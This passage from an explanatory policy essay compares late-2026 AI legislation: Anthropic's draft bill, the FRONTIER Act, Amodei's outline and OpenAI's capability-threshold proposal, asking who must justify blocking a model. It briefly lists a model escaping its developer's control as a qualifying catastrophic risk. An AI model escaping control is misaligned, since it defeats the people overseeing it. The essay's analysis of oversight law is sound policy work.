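In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill puts a heavier burden on the government. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

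According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. An Anthropic spokesperson told The Business Times (*Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*) that the draft lets the government "block or deter dangerous deployments". Both descriptions can be accurate, since the draft grants this power but makes it hard to use.

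Anthropic reasonably argues for involving a judge first. An official could use a power to suspend models against a company the administration dislikes, and a court would force the government to show its evidence in time to prevent that. But the model would presumably stay in use while the lawyers prepared. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and the two sides argue about it afterward. Because the risk is imminent by definition, whether the suspension comes before or after the argument may matter more than the standard of proof.

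On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive moved some way towards putting the burden on developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five elements, including risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the pace of development. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that government agencies or licensed third parties would run the tests, and that the authorities could block training or release if a model's capabilities passed set limits without matching improvements in safeguards. States could adopt stricter rules than the federal minimum, whereas the October draft would have overridden state laws on frontier AI.

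Amodei would also keep companies liable for the harm they cause even when they follow the rules. A lawsuit could then reveal a developer's internal reasons, as one did in the census case, but only after someone had been hurt. His proposal is still an outline, and it may not be clear who would have to prove what until it is drafted as a bill.

### OpenAI's proposal

Hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient each time their models are about to pass a capability threshold. Kestrel's developer could not show this, because it can no longer support C1.

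InfoCom reports that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. The requirement to "demonstrate" means little unless someone has the power to reject a demonstration. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published scores, which come from its internal code. A critic might therefore be unable to show that a model had reached the threshold at which OpenAI would have to give an argument.

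| Proposal | Who must justify | What they must show | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, regular assessments | The largest developers | How they will correct weaknesses | A licensed assessor, then the Department of Commerce |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | The commerce secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk | The developer in writing, then a hearing and the courts if it objects |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | The Department of Commerce | A near-term risk from one of three sources | A federal judge, before any block |
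| Amodei's outline, November 2026 | Developers, through required tests | Safeguards that keep up with capabilities | Government agencies or licensed third parties |
| OpenAI's proposal, November 2026 | Developers | Sufficient safeguards at each threshold | Not settled |

None of these proposals is law. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that in September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a possible floor vote in December. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes in January lapses and must be reintroduced. Some legislators want to avoid arguing over individual models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Under that bill, no safety case for such a system would be enough.
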